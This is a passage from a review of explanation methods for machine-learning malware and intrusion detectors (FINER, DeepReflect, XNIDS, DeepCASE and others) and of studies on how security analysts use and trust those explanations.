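3. It puts the meanings in order, with activation at startup first and data collection before internet access.
4. It converts the ordered list into a description, using ten basic malicious behaviours that Wu and colleagues identified by studying malware.

If the list contains activation at startup, the phone's identification number and internet access, the resulting description is that the app launches at startup, collects device information and sends it to a remote server. This is much easier to understand than three feature names. To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues broke the descriptions and expert reports into small units of behaviour and counted the matches. For a sample of the Adrd family, the description contained five of the experts' six units and nothing extra, which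 gives an F1 score of 0.91. It omitted that the malware downloads further components. On 50 samples with expert reports, the average score rose from 0.45 with one feature to 0.92 with six, then fell to 0.58 with ten as less relevant behaviour entered the descriptions.

The description contains a claim that the features do not support. The features show that the app can read the identification number and access the internet, but not that it sends the number anywhere. XMal adds that step because malware often behaves this way. A harmless weather app could start when the phone does, read the number to check a licence and download a forecast. If XMal flagged the app for those features, it would wrongly describe it as stealing data. Scores on known malware do not reveal this error, because the description is usually true of those apps.

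Attention weights may also be unfaithful explanations of the model's output. Wu and colleagues argue that these weights avoid the error of approximating a model from outside, since they are part of the model. But αⱼ measures only how much of a feature reaches the later layers, where the feature might have no effect on the output or count towards classifying the app as harmless. The removal test described earlier could check for this.

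Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs*, chose features for their meaning instead. They argue that many detectors use features unrelated to what an app does, or so many features that the effect of each is hard to see. Their detector builds a graph of which functions call which, follows it from the points where the app can start running, and lists the API calls that belong to critical parts of Android. A neural network classifies the app from this list, and SHAP explains the verdict. They report accuracy comparable to that of leading detectors on more than 40,000 apps.

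Soi and colleagues' use of API calls improves on Drebin in one respect, because an API call is closer to an action than a permission is. But they leave out the manifest's permissions and other declarations, so their model has no feature for BOOT_COMPLETED. In the flashlight example, that was the only one of the three features that gave any information about when the app might act.

### Designing explanations within these limits

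A developer can improve these explanations without changing the classifier, for instance by grouping related features and adding up their contributions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the features counting towards malware in the flashlight app add up to 6.0, and that five of them, which concern text messages, together contribute 2.4. An explanation that attributes 40% of the case for malware to text messaging is clearer than five separate lines, and it provides the total that Daoudi and colleagues found missing. The groups have to match something an analyst would investigate. For example, He and colleagues considered grouping EMBER's features by the part of the file they come from, but judged the result too coarse to be useful.

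Each feature should also link to its place in the code. Drebin already scans the disassembled code to collect its strings, so it could store the function in which it found each one. The model would never need this information, but the analyst could go straight from Runtime.exec to the code around it. For BOOT_COMPLETED, the link would lead to the component that receives the notification. For hashed features, the tool would also have to keep the original names. The link shows where a feature occurs but not whether the surrounding code is malicious. Explanations that score whole functions are meant to narrow that gap. The link also fails for code that the app downloads or decrypts while running. Arp and colleagues note that Drebin can detect the calls that load such code but cannot inspect the code itself.

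An explanation's wording should match the evidence. Drebin's template for network addresses describes the app as communicating with a host, although Drebin has only found the address in the code and never runs the app. "The code contains the address lebar.gicp.net" would be accurate. Static analysis can show what an app requests or contains, but seldom what it does. The explanation should also list what the features cannot show, such as which number receives a message, which Drebin does not record. This takes little work, because the limits depend on how the tool collects its features and are the same for every app.

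### When known patterns are enough

In triage, the analyst only has to decide whether to dismiss the alert, block the app or pass it on, which does not require a full account of the malware. A flashlight app has no obvious reason to send text messages or run external commands, so the three features could be enough for the analyst to decide within seconds that the app needs a closer look. Only whoever investigates next would need to know which command the app runs.

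He and colleagues partly accept this argument. They think existing attribution methods suit pattern-based classifiers better than data-driven ones, because experts can recognise the features and the models are simple enough to explain faithfully. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, removing a small share of the top-ranked features lowered the score by 0.5. They also say that analysts gained useful insights from the explanations, but they cite the benchmark by Warnecke and colleagues, which did not test whether anyone triaged alerts faster or more accurately.

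Drebin's false alarms show where quick triage is likely to go wrong. Arp and colleagues found that most of them were apps that used text messages and accessed sensitive data, like much of the malware. The explanations for a harmless messaging app and a malicious one can therefore look alike. Arp and colleagues suggest that the user compare the listed functions with the app's intended purpose, which Drebin does not record. This works for a flashlight app that sends text messages, but helps much less when malware is hidden inside a copy of a real messaging app.

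## Explanations in units that analysts work with

Classifiers that take in raw program elements avoid the shallow features of Drebin and EMBER, but their explanations can be too fine-grained to help an analyst. He and colleagues give the example of an app that DAMD, the Android detector that reads opcodes, labelled as malware with 100% confidence. The ten opcodes that LIME scored highest are scattered throughout the app's sequence of 28,245, so an analyst who followed them up would find isolated instructions in unrelated places. No single one of these opcodes is malicious, and harmless apps contain them too. DAMD's features have a high semantic capacity, but that is of little use when the explanation consists of single opcodes.

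One remedy is to assign the scores to intelligible components, which are units that analysts already work with. For malware, the component is usually a function, because reverse engineers read programs function by function. For source code, it can be a single token, such as a variable, an operator or an API name. The right component depends on the task, so He and colleagues let the analyst choose it. The analyst can also merge components that are known to be unimportant.

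### From instruction scores to function scores

For gradient-based methods, a function's score is the sum of the absolute scores inside it:

S(F) = Σ |aᵢ|, over every input number i that belongs to function F

Here aᵢ is the attribution of input number i. Suppose an app has three functions with four instructions each. (The numbers are invented, with one score per instruction.)

| Function | Instruction scores | Instructions in the top three | Sum of absolute scores | Sum with signs |
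|---|---|---|---|---|
| readContacts | 0.10, 0.09, 0.10, 0.09 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| checkUpdate | 0.11, −0.08, 0.01, −0.09 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| drawMenu | 0.14, 0.12, 0.01, 0.00 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The top three instructions include two from drawMenu and one from checkUpdate, but none from readContacts, where every instruction contributes a moderate amount. Adding up the scores in each function puts readContacts first.

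He and colleagues compared adding with counting, measuring faithfulness by the drop in the model's prediction. When they picked the functions that contained the most top-ranked features, the drop was on average 55% smaller than with adding for DAMD and 31% smaller for DR-VGG, the Windows malware detector. The two approaches shared fewer than half of their chosen functions.

Summing absolute values can give a high rank to a function that, on balance, made the app look harmless. For example, checkUpdate ranks second, although its signed scores add up to slightly less than zero. The sum also favours long functions, since an extra instruction can raise it but never lower it.

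Perturbation-based methods replace whole functions with material from harmless programs, instead of switching off single instructions, and record how the classifier's score changes. LIME's linear model then has one coefficient per function, so no scores need to be added up. This also reduces computation, because a program has far fewer functions than instructions. On 20 samples for each of the two malware detectors, it cut the running time of LIME and LEMNA by 53% to 99%. Shapley values became possible to compute, whereas the computation had run out of memory on individual features.

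### How FINER works

FINER, the framework that He and colleagues built around this idea, also tries to make the function scores more faithful. It divides the work as follows:

1. The analyst supplies a procedure that splits an item into components, and states how many components they are prepared to inspect. For programs, existing tools such as Androguard and Binary Ninja can find the functions.
2. The model developer fine-tunes the classifier on altered copies of its training data.
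3. For each flagged item, the system runs several attribution methods, measures how faithful each one is on that item, and combines their scores accordingly.

Fine-tuning would be simple with labels marking the malicious functions in thousands of programs, but no one has made them, so He and colleagues use the classifier's own attributions instead. For each batch of training data, they compute plain gradients and mark the highest-scored components, about 25 functions per program for the two malware detectors. They then build three kinds of new training example, taking the replacement material from harmless files in the same batch.

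| New example | How it is made | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitised sample | Detected malware, with the marked functions replaced | Harmless |
| Variant | Detected malware, with everything except the marked functions replaced | Malicious |
| Counterexample | A false alarm, with either part replaced | Harmless |

A sanitised sample imitates the removal of malicious code, and a variant imitates an attacker who hides the same code in a different program. The classifier then minimises a combined error:

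L = L(original data) + λ₁ L(sanitised) + λ₂ L(variants) + λ₃ L(counterexamples)

Each L is the ordinary classification error on that set, and the λ values determine how much each addition counts. Only some of the network's parameters change.

The last step gives method i a weight based on dᵢ, the prediction drop it achieves on the item in question:

wᵢ = max(dᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(dⱼ, 0)

If integrated gradients, LIME and LEMNA achieve drops of 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. LEMNA's weight is 0 because replacing the functions it chose made the program look slightly more malicious. Each function's scores from the different methods are rescaled to make them comparable, and their weighted sum is the function's final score. The weights differ from item to item, which matters because every attribution method fails on some inputs.

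### Gains in faithfulness

He and colleagues tested FINER on three data-driven classifiers. They trained and tested DAMD on 17,549 apps from 2017 to 2019 because its original dataset was too small and too old. They used 59,703 Windows programs for DR-VGG and the original dataset for VulDeePecker. The table shows the average drop in prediction after replacing 25 functions (10 tokens for VulDeePecker), where a larger drop is better.

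| Classifier | Best single method, original classifier | Same method, fine-tuned classifier | Weighted combination of six methods | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 0.130 | 0.159 | 0.178 | 98.3%, 98.4% |
| DR-VGG | 0.103 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 88.8%, 90.4% |
| VulDeePecker | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.592 | 91.8%, 92.0% |

All six methods became more faithful on all three classifiers, by between 3% and 82%, without reducing accuracy. The weighting also matters, since for VulDeePecker an unweighted sum of the six methods' scores gave a drop of 0.543, worse than the 0.572 from DeepLIFT alone.

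In absolute terms, the drops for the two malware detectors are still small. An analyst who reads DAMD's top 25 functions has seen the code behind less than a fifth of the score. He et al. had to replace about 1,000 functions in DAMD's apps, and 350 in DR-VGG's programs, before the score fell by half a point. The programs may contain so much redundant evidence that no small set of functions decides the verdict. The attribution methods may also be choosing the wrong functions, and the prediction drop is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

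Part of the gain follows almost directly from the training, because the prediction drop is nearly the same as the training goal. Fine-tuning rewards the classifier for labeling a program harmless once harmless material has replaced the program's highest-scored functions. The prediction drop measures how far the score falls after the same replacement, though on new files.

He and colleagues also ran a check further from the training goal, in which they replaced individual features instead of functions. DAMD still improved by 21% on average. They report a 93% improvement for DR-VGG, but replacing the top features raised the original classifier's malware score by 0.03 to 0.06 and left the fine-tuned classifier's score almost unchanged. The score should have fallen if those features had mattered to the verdict.

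The labels of the sanitised samples can also be wrong. Rbot, a malicious program discussed below, has 440 functions, of which 92 are malicious. In DR-VGG's training, the marked part is the top 2.5% of functions, or 11 for a program of this size. Even if all 11 were malicious, 81 malicious functions would remain in a file that the classifier is trained to label harmless. Training on such files did not lower accuracy on ordinary files. It could still help an attacker who disguises only the most conspicuous functions, and He and colleagues leave attacks on the system to future work.

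Fine-tuning also changes the model that the explanations describe. This is harmless for an analyst as long as the company deploys the fine-tuned version, because the explanation then describes the classifier that raised the alert. But fine-tuning first could hide flaws from a developer who wants to debug the original classifier. For example, when He and colleagues replaced the top functions in DR-VGG's malware, the original classifier's average malware score went up, and they concluded that it based most of its decisions on artefacts.

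### Testing against labelled functions

To test whether the highlighted functions are malicious, which faithfulness does not measure, He and colleagues used three malware samples with labelled functions: Rbot, Pegasus and Carbanak. Pegasus and Carbanak consist of six files each, so there are 13 files in total, with between 25 and 999 functions per file. The fine-tuning did not use these labels, so this is the most independent test of FINER.

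The measure was again the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the probability that a malicious function ranks above a harmless one. FINER averaged 0.896 over the 13 files, compared with 0.779 for DeepReflect, an earlier tool built for the same task, and 0.676 for integrated gradients applied to the original DR-VGG. He and colleagues report that FINER improved on DeepReflect by 17.75% on average, the mean of the relative gains on the 13 files.

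The most useful result for an analyst came from a Pegasus file that steals Windows passwords from memory. The two functions FINER ranked highest decrypt and dump the stolen data, so the analyst would have started with the relevant code.

Five of the 13 files provide little evidence because each contains only one or two malicious functions, and a single function moving up or down the ranking can change the AUC a lot. The largest gain, 64%, comes from a Carbanak file with two malicious functions among 234. The comparison with integrated gradients changes both the classifier and the attribution method, so it does not show which of FINER's two improvements helped.

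DeepReflect had the higher AUC on two files. On the first, from Pegasus, both tools placed three malicious functions in their top ten. The published figures conflict for the second, a Carbanak file with one malicious function among 107. DeepReflect's AUC of 0.957 would put that function about fifth, but He and colleagues say it came 41st, while FINER ranked it 11th. A rank of 41st would give an AUC of 0.623, which is the value they list for DeepReflect on the neighbouring Carbanak file, so the two values may have been swapped. Swapping them back would change which Carbanak file DeepReflect had the higher AUC on, but would barely affect the average.

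### Five analysts' opinions

Five malware analysts consulted by He and colleagues first compared explanations of DAMD that highlighted opcodes with ones that highlighted functions, and all five thought the functions would be more useful. They then analysed Windows malware samples, which had 71 functions on average and took around 26 minutes each. After reading the code, they always chose FINER's explanation over DeepReflect's. They rated the chosen explanations 4 out of 5 on average, and in some cases estimated that the explanation could save more than 70% of the manual work.

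These are informed opinions, since the analysts had just read the programs. But they had no explanation while they worked, and no second group analysed the same samples with one, so the 70% is a guess about time that nobody measured. The average of 4 covers only the explanations the analysts had already preferred.

The analysts also said that a list of suspicious functions would be more useful if it showed how data and control pass between them, which FINER does not do. For example, one function may collect passwords and another may send data over the network, but this is theft only if the passwords reach the second function. He et al. reply that this would take work beyond the attribution method, on the features or on the presentation.

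### DeepReflect and unfamiliar code

*DeepReflect* (Downing, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) highlights functions without explaining a verdict. Downing and colleagues consulted four malware analysts, who wanted a tool that could locate and label malicious functions. Training a classifier to do this would require many labelled functions, which no public dataset had, so the team instead trained a neural network only on harmless software and used it to look for code that differed from that software.

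The tool describes each program by its first 20,000 basic blocks. Each block has 18 features, which count things like arithmetic instructions, calls to the file system and links to other blocks. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses this description and then tries to rebuild it. Having practised only on harmless programs, it should make larger errors on code that harmless programs seldom contain. The error for block b is

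E(b) = (1/18) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the block's i-th feature and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value. DeepReflect marks blocks whose error exceeds a threshold and highlights the functions they belong to. It then groups similar highlighted functions from many malware samples, so that an analyst's label for a few functions can extend to the rest of the group.

The tool gives no verdict, so faithfulness does not apply. It is only for external use. Downing and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on the harmless programs chosen for training. If none of those programs used a network, all network code would look suspicious. If they included remote desktop software, the tool might overlook malware that takes control of a computer in the same way.

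The abstract reports that DeepReflect finds 80% of malicious components, compared with 43% for CAPA, a tool based on hand-written rules, and that it reduces the number of functions an analyst has to examine by 85% on average. For the comparison with CAPA, Downing and colleagues chose thresholds at which DeepReflect found 80% of the malicious functions in Rbot, Pegasus and Carbanak. The 85% reduction comes from a stricter threshold, at which it found only about 40% of the malicious functions in the same samples.

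At that setting, DeepReflect highlighted 69 malicious and 172 harmless functions in the three samples. The true ratio is somewhat better, because Downing and colleagues could not locate 14% to 30% of the malicious functions in the compiled programs and counted them as harmless. One of the malicious functions DeepReflect missed in Rbot launches denial-of-service attacks by calling three others. It may have looked ordinary because it mostly contains calls.

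Counting functions also exaggerates how much work the analyst saves. DeepReflect highlighted 24 of the 664 functions in an average sample, but the highlighted functions were longer, averaging 96 basic blocks compared with 17 for all functions. By these averages, the analyst would still have to review about a fifth of the code. This estimate is approximate, because the largest highlighted function in the published figures is bigger than the largest function overall.

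In the evaluation, five analysts with two to seven years' experience checked DeepReflect's output but did not use it to do their jobs. They labelled 177 highlighted functions, each of which took 15 to 30 minutes and sometimes longer. The groups they formed by hand matched DeepReflect's in 89.7% of cases. Downing and colleagues based their error estimate on 119 functions, 39% of which the analysts judged harmless.

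In a separate trial, one analyst ran the tool on a malware sample he had analysed before. It highlighted 15 functions, 13 of them correctly, including one he had missed. The result is promising, but it comes from one analyst and one sample.

Wrong highlights can waste more of an analyst's time than it takes to dismiss them. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a study of reverse engineers assisted by a language model. When the model confidently reported a vulnerability that did not exist, experts often investigated it, and sometimes spent much longer on the function than they would have without the model's help.

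Later work has reduced this problem. *基于二进制重构的恶意函数异常检测方法* (田, 彭 and colleagues, 2024) describes MalMiner, which also trains an autoencoder on harmless software but describes whole functions, including their place in the program's control flow. At the same recall of about 80%, its false-positive rate was 16 percentage points lower than DeepReflect's.

### Showing the calls between functions

MalwareExpert comes closer to what the five analysts asked for, because its explanations consist of calls from one function to another. *Guided Malware Sample Analysis based on Graph Neural Networks*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, represents a program as a graph in which each function is a node and each call is an edge. A neural network turns the instructions of each function into a list of 100 numbers. The detector, a separate graph neural network, then passes information along the calls and labels the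 whole program.

The simplest of its explanation methods deletes one call at a time and records how the verdict changes. A variant also deletes the two functions that the call connects. The third method, GNNExplainer, trains a small extra network to find the part of the graph that preserves the most information about the verdict. Each method ranks the calls, and the analyst sees the top ones drawn as a diagram. This covers control flow but not data flow, because the calls don't show what data passes between functions.

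To check the rankings, Chen and colleagues used notes that reverse engineers had shared through Lumina, a service for users of the disassembler IDA Pro. They assumed that people annotate the functions they find interesting. For three ransomware samples, they measured how many of the top-ranked calls an analyst would need in order to reach every annotated function within a given number of steps along the graph.

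The best result with three steps was for a sample called Phobos, where 2% of the calls (about 16 of 807) led to 30 annotated functions. This result is hard to interpret because the test included no comparison with randomly chosen calls. Phobos has only 291 functions, and three steps in any direction from 16 calls could reach many of them.

The detector recognised WannaCry as malware without having seen any ransomware in training, but GNNExplainer needed about 90% of the calls to cover the annotated functions. After Chen and colleagues added 200 ransomware samples and retrained the detector, it was about as accurate as before, but the share of calls needed fell to 15%.

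Their explanation is that ransomware shares some behaviour with other malware, such as making sure it survives a restart, and that this behaviour was enough for a correct verdict. The functions that search for files and encrypt them, which matter most to someone analysing ransomware, had played little part in it. If this is right, the first explanation may have been faithful to the model and still pointed away from what the analyst needed. The remedy was to change the training data, because a better attribution method would have reported the same reliance on shared behaviour.

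In 2025, researchers also began to test language models on the same unit, the function. *Beyond Classification* (2025) divides malware auditing into stages, starting with finding the few malicious functions among thousands of harmless ones. *On Benchmarking Code LLMs for Android Malware Analysis* (2025) has models produce a summary, a more meaningful name and a maliciousness score for each function. Like a function-level attribution, the score can direct analysts to suspicious functions. The name and summary add a description of what each function does, which a highlighted address does not provide. But the score is the language model's own judgement of the code, so it does not explain why a separate classifier flagged the program.

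### From network alerts to defence rules

For an analyst who handles network alerts, the useful units are things that a firewall can block, such as a connection, a machine or an address, rather than functions. In *XNIDS*, Wei, Li and colleagues convert explanations of intrusion alerts into firewall rules.

An intrusion detector often judges a packet in the light of earlier packets, so an explanation of the latest packet alone would be incomplete. XNIDS first looks for a short stretch of history that reproduces the detector's score to within 0.01. It lengthens or shortens the stretch until it finds one, then tries leaving out packets by host and by protocol. Next it makes altered copies of the remaining packets, drawing more heavily on recent ones, and fits a linear model to the detector's scores. The model's coefficients β minimise

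(1/2n) ‖y − g‖² + (1 − α) λ Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + α λ ‖β‖₁

Here y contains the detector's scores for n altered copies, and g contains the linear model's estimates. β_q lists the coefficients for a group q of p_q related features, such as all those describing TCP. The second term removes whole groups from the explanation, and the third removes single features within a group. The constant λ sets the strength of both terms, and α sets the balance between them. Grouping features this way suits network data better than LEMNA's assumption that neighbouring features matter equally, because TCP and UDP features can be neighbours in the data even though a packet cannot use both protocols.

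On four intrusion detectors, XNIDS was more faithful than LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Its score in the removal test (the area under the curve, where lower is better) ranged from 0.316 to 0.430. Layer-wise relevance propagation came second on all four detectors, with scores from 0.409 to 0.507.

Wei and colleagues use an example to show how the rules work. The explanation of an alert lists TCP, the SYN flag (which opens a connection) and the address 157.240.14.35. XNIDS turns this into a rule in three steps:

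1. It decides how widely the rule should apply. Twelve of the relevant packets come from the same address, more than share a protocol or a port, so the source is probably one machine. Only one protocol is involved, so the rule covers a single connection.
2. It adjusts the rule to the network operator's policy. A passive policy blocks only connections, an assertive one keeps the scope from the first step, and an aggressive one blocks the whole machine. The operator in the example has chosen the aggressive policy. Services on the operator's whitelist are exempt.
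3. It writes the rule in a general format, with an expiry time, and translates it into the syntax of the firewall in use.

The result is a rule that drops everything from 157.240.14.35. Wei and colleagues generated rules for four common defence tools in this way.

This is the most direct external use of an explanation, and the one where a spurious feature could do the most damage. A faithful explanation of Nadeem and colleagues' detector would list the source port, and an automatic rule could then block harmless traffic while the attacker switched to another port. A source address can also mislead, because attackers can forge it in a SYN packet. The expiry time and the whitelist limit the damage but do not reveal that the rule is wrong. An analyst who reviews the rule before it takes effect might notice the error.

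*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework that explains the decisions behind alerts to analysts in terms that match their knowledge of the domain.

### Anomalies and sequences of events

Some detectors learn only what normal activity looks like and raise an alert when something deviates from it. The analyst needs to know both which features deviate and what normal would have been. DeepAID, which Han, Wang and colleagues published in 2021, searches for a reference, which is an input that the detector accepts as normal and that differs from the anomaly in as few features as possible. The analyst sees the two side by side. In a hypothetical example, a machine contacted 400 addresses in a minute and the reference shows 6, which suggests a network scan. DeepAID can also store analysts'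 interpretations of past anomalies and match new ones against them.

The reference resembles a counterfactual explanation and can likewise describe traffic that could not exist. It also shows only what the detector would have accepted. If the detector was trained on a week of light traffic, the reference will show less traffic than the network normally carries.

Many alerts are hard to interpret without context. A failed login is routine alone, but less so after a port scan and before a large upload. DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, therefore treats an event and its context as the unit of explanation. A neural network learns to predict each security event from earlier events on the same machine, and its attention weights indicate which of those earlier events mattered for the prediction. DeepCASE then groups events of the same type that have similar weighted contexts.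 An analyst examines a few sequences from each group, and the system applies the analyst's decision to the rest of the group and to later sequences that match. It sends the analyst any event that it cannot predict from context or that fits no known group.

Most of the saving comes from the grouping, because one decision can settle many alerts. A mistaken decision affects just as many, so the quality of the context matters. The attention weights may also be unfaithful, like those of XMal. Unfaithful weights could put attacks and routine activity in the same group, and an analyst who inspected only a few harmless members would dismiss the attacks too.

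## What analysts ask for and whether explanations help them

Researchers have used four measures to study how analysts respond to explanations: what analysts say they want, how much they trust a tool, how often their decisions are right, and how long those decisions take. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. An analyst might work more slowly because of detail they asked for, or overlook a tool's mistakes because they trust it more. The five analysts' estimate of how much work FINER could save was their opinion rather than a measurement of time spent.

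### What practitioners would use an explanation for

Mink and colleagues recruited their 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022 and interviewed each for about an hour. Only two were security analysts by job title. Seven were managers, three were security engineers, three were researchers, two were developers, and one was a penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The interviewers showed them four sample explanations, adapted to tasks they knew:

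- Highlighted features are the features that mattered most for the verdict, such as a file's requests to a server known to control malware.
- Prediction confidence is a number, such as 90%, for how sure the model is.
- Similar examples are past items with related features, such as three known malware files that resemble the flagged one.
- Highlighted history is a selection of past events involving the same item, such as earlier attacks in which the file appeared.

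Most participants liked all four, and only two thought none would meet their needs, so their approval gives a designer little help in choosing between them. How participants would use each one is more informative. Ten talked about judging whether the model was right, and nine about understanding the event it had flagged.

| Explanation | Thought it would help | To judge the model | To understand the event |
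|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 7 | 5 (counted together with history) |
| Highlighted history | 16 | 2 | 5 (counted together with features) |
| Similar examples | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Prediction confidence | 14 | 6 | 0 |

These numbers show who raised a point in an open conversation. They are not votes, and Mink and colleagues do not generalise from them.

The two goals only roughly match internal and external use. Developers wanted to check whether their model had learned the intended features, which is an internal use. Analysts wanted to judge the model to decide whether to follow up an alert, which is an external use. Those who wanted to understand the event hoped the model would reveal patterns they had missed. One manager expected to remember such a pattern and look for it in later cases. This can work only if the features record something about the attack, which Drebin's and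 EMBER's often do not.

### Confidence scores and hand-written rules

Nobody mentioned confidence scores as a way to understand an event, because a score measures only the model's certainty. A file that a model calls malicious with 90% confidence could be stealing passwords or showing unwanted advertisements.

The score is more useful for deciding what to examine first. One manager suggested investigating by hand whenever the model's confidence was below 70%, and added that executives responsible for risk find a percentage easy to grasp. One of the researchers disliked the idea for high-stakes decisions, where "you don't want to be 72% confident". A threshold also makes sense only if the scores are accurate, meaning that about 70% of the verdicts given with 70% confidence are right.

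Participants generally found hand-written rules easier to use than machine-learning tools. Thirteen complained about the usability of machine-learning tools and only two about that of rules. An analyst can trace an alert back to the rule that raised it, but the rule may still need explaining, because rule sets grow complicated and the person reading the alert often did not write the rule. One manager said that analysts who cannot interpret an alert look for the rule's author to ask what it means. A researcher who maintains both rules and models tests them the same way, by running them on historical data and checking for false alarms.

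Replacing a neural network with a readable rule or a plain sum like Drebin's makes the model easier to inspect. But an analyst who doesn't know why someone chose the condition may still not understand the alert.

### Requests and fears

Most requests were about the attack and the response to it. One manager wanted to know who the attacker was, whether the attack was targeted or random, and which addresses and ports to block so that an intruder could not move to another machine. The same manager considered specific advice riskier than a general explanation, since acting on wrong advice can make things worse. Another manager saw little need for such advice because their SOC already had playbooks (approved procedures for each kind of incident), and a tool's suggestions might conflict with them.

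One engineer wanted to see how colleagues had handled similar alerts. If 50 experienced analysts had given such alerts low priority, the engineer would probably work on something else first. That would save time, but it could spread a bad habit through the team.

Participants wanted filters on similar examples. A developer reported that the closest matches worldwide had confused people, and recommended matches from the user's own environment. One manager would limit them to the last 90 to 120 days because attackers' campaigns change. Showing such examples requires the company to keep old data, and practitioners found it hard to decide how much to store and for how long.

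Similar examples could also partly solve the problem described earlier, that analysts never see explanations of missed attacks. If the model flags a packet today but let an identical one through two weeks ago, the engineer quoted above would investigate both. The earlier packet may have been an attack that nobody noticed.

Analysts also asked for timelines showing which users an attack affected and when, and for natural-language queries. They wanted to know what had changed when a model was retrained, as a clue to how attackers were changing.

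The main fear was that explanations would create more work. One manager had yet to find a tool whose alerts did not need investigating, so an explanation would be extra reading unless it shortened the investigation. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. One of the two analysts suggested warning users that the tool can be wrong and showing them the evidence against its verdict. A manager worried that explanations might reveal to customers how a product works internally, and wanted to be able to redact them.

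### How much explanation analysts can use

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust*, reached more people who handle alerts themselves. They surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts (nine Tier 1, eleven Tier 2 and four Tier 3). The interviewees had a median of four years' experience. The survey included screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines, and asked which formats people would trust and act on. But they give hardly any survey results as numbers, so their findings are based mainly on the interviews.

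The interviewees wanted to see where a threat came from, any known signs of an attack, and what to do next. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores while an alert was open, but they valued a short reason, such as an email's link to a known malicious domain.

Context mattered for the same reasons as in Mink and colleagues' interviews. One SOC manager said a percentage would mean more with context about how the model produced it, such as the logs or past incidents used. Another participant complained that a popular detection product lacked "the organizational perspective". It might lack information, for instance, about how valuable a machine is or what its user normally does.

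Analysts also think about incidents rather than single alerts. A phishing email followed by a user gaining new privileges may be one attack, but most explanations cover each alert separately. DeepCASE, which uses earlier events to explain an event, comes closer to what these analysts described.

Rastogi and colleagues recommend that explanations give Tier 1 analysts a short summary and an action, Tier 2 analysts a connected account of events, and Tier 3 analysts details of the model. These recommendations are plausible, but the one for Tier 3 relies on four interviews. Several of the more experienced participants said that basic attack descriptions and step-by-step advice were mainly useful to newcomers.

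They also propose a curve on which trust rises with moderate detail and falls when the detail becomes excessive. To draw it, they rated the complexity of the explanation each interviewee described and the trust that interviewee expressed, then averaged the trust ratings at each level of complexity. The curve therefore summarises what people said about explanations. Testing it would require an experiment that varies the amount of detail and observes what analysts do.

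A pilot test of the team's own design seems to offer more direct evidence, but the paper does not state how many analysts took part or how the team assigned them to the interfaces. Analysts triaged ten alerts, averaging 3.3 minutes per alert with the new interface and 4.1 minutes with a basic one. Perceived workload was 18% lower with the new interface. The paper also reports that analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. That is an improvement only if the model's confidence is justified, since analysts who match an overconfident model will trust it too much.

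### The work of reading explanations

Singh and Mulgund (2025) call the effort of interpreting and checking a machine's reasons "explanation load" in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* ("infobesity" means information overload). AI tools reduce the number of alerts, but each remaining case comes with confidence scores, attributions and records of where the evidence came from, all of which someone has to read and verify.

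The paper draws on 12 interviews with threat-intelligence analysts, detection engineers and chief information security officers. The University at Buffalo's news item *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports 32 interviews across finance, health care, technology and other industries, presumably because the study had grown. AI wrote the news item, and university staff edited it.

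Singh and Mulgund describe four changes in how people work. People shift their attention from the alert to the explanation. Their trust in the AI rises after a visible success and falls after a failure. Teams develop routines for handling disagreements with the AI, such as second opinions and dual approvals. And when people consider overriding the AI, they think about whether they could defend the decision to an auditor or regulator.

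An analyst who already knows what to do may still need a record of the explanation to justify the decision afterwards. Analysts in senior and reporting roles made a similar point to Rastogi and colleagues, stressing that explanations should be traceable and reproducible. An alert can later feed into a compliance review or a legal report, whose readers might want the full detail that analysts skip during triage.

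The interviews show that people experience explanations as work, but none of this evidence establishes that explanations take more time than they save. Testing that would require measuring how long analysts spend reading explanations and how much investigation they then avoid.

### When more trust is a problem

Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable a tool is. Over-reliance means accepting verdicts that the user should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting good ones. To see why a trust score cannot replace a measurement of accuracy, suppose that a tool is right about 80 of 100 alerts. (The numbers are invented.)

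| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 80 | 90 |
| With persuasive explanations | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 95 | 85 |

The explanations make the analyst agree with the tool more often, and a questionnaire would probably show higher trust, but the analyst now makes five more mistakes.

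Research outside security suggests that this can happen. Cau (2025) summarises experiments in which people trusted an AI more when it displayed high confidence, and agreed with it more when told it was accurate on test data. Neither cue shows whether a particular verdict is correct. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports a similar effect in simulated SOC work, where the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed participants towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

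Rastogi and colleagues' interviews also raise a concern, because participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if its explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. One reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time, because analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. They might learn this if they kept checking, but an analyst who closes an alert because of a convincing explanation may never find out that it was a real attack.

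Too little explanation also causes problems. A usability study that Mink and colleagues cite tested two machine-learning tools with six US Navy analysts on a cyber range, a closed network built for exercises. The analysts had no clear idea of how the tools produced their scores, so they mistrusted or misused the tools. The tools also had confusing interfaces and missing documentation, so a better explanation of the scores would have fixed only part of the problem. Neither education nor years of experience predicted how well the analysts did, but six people are too few to rule out a connection.

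### ContextBuddy: choosing what to show

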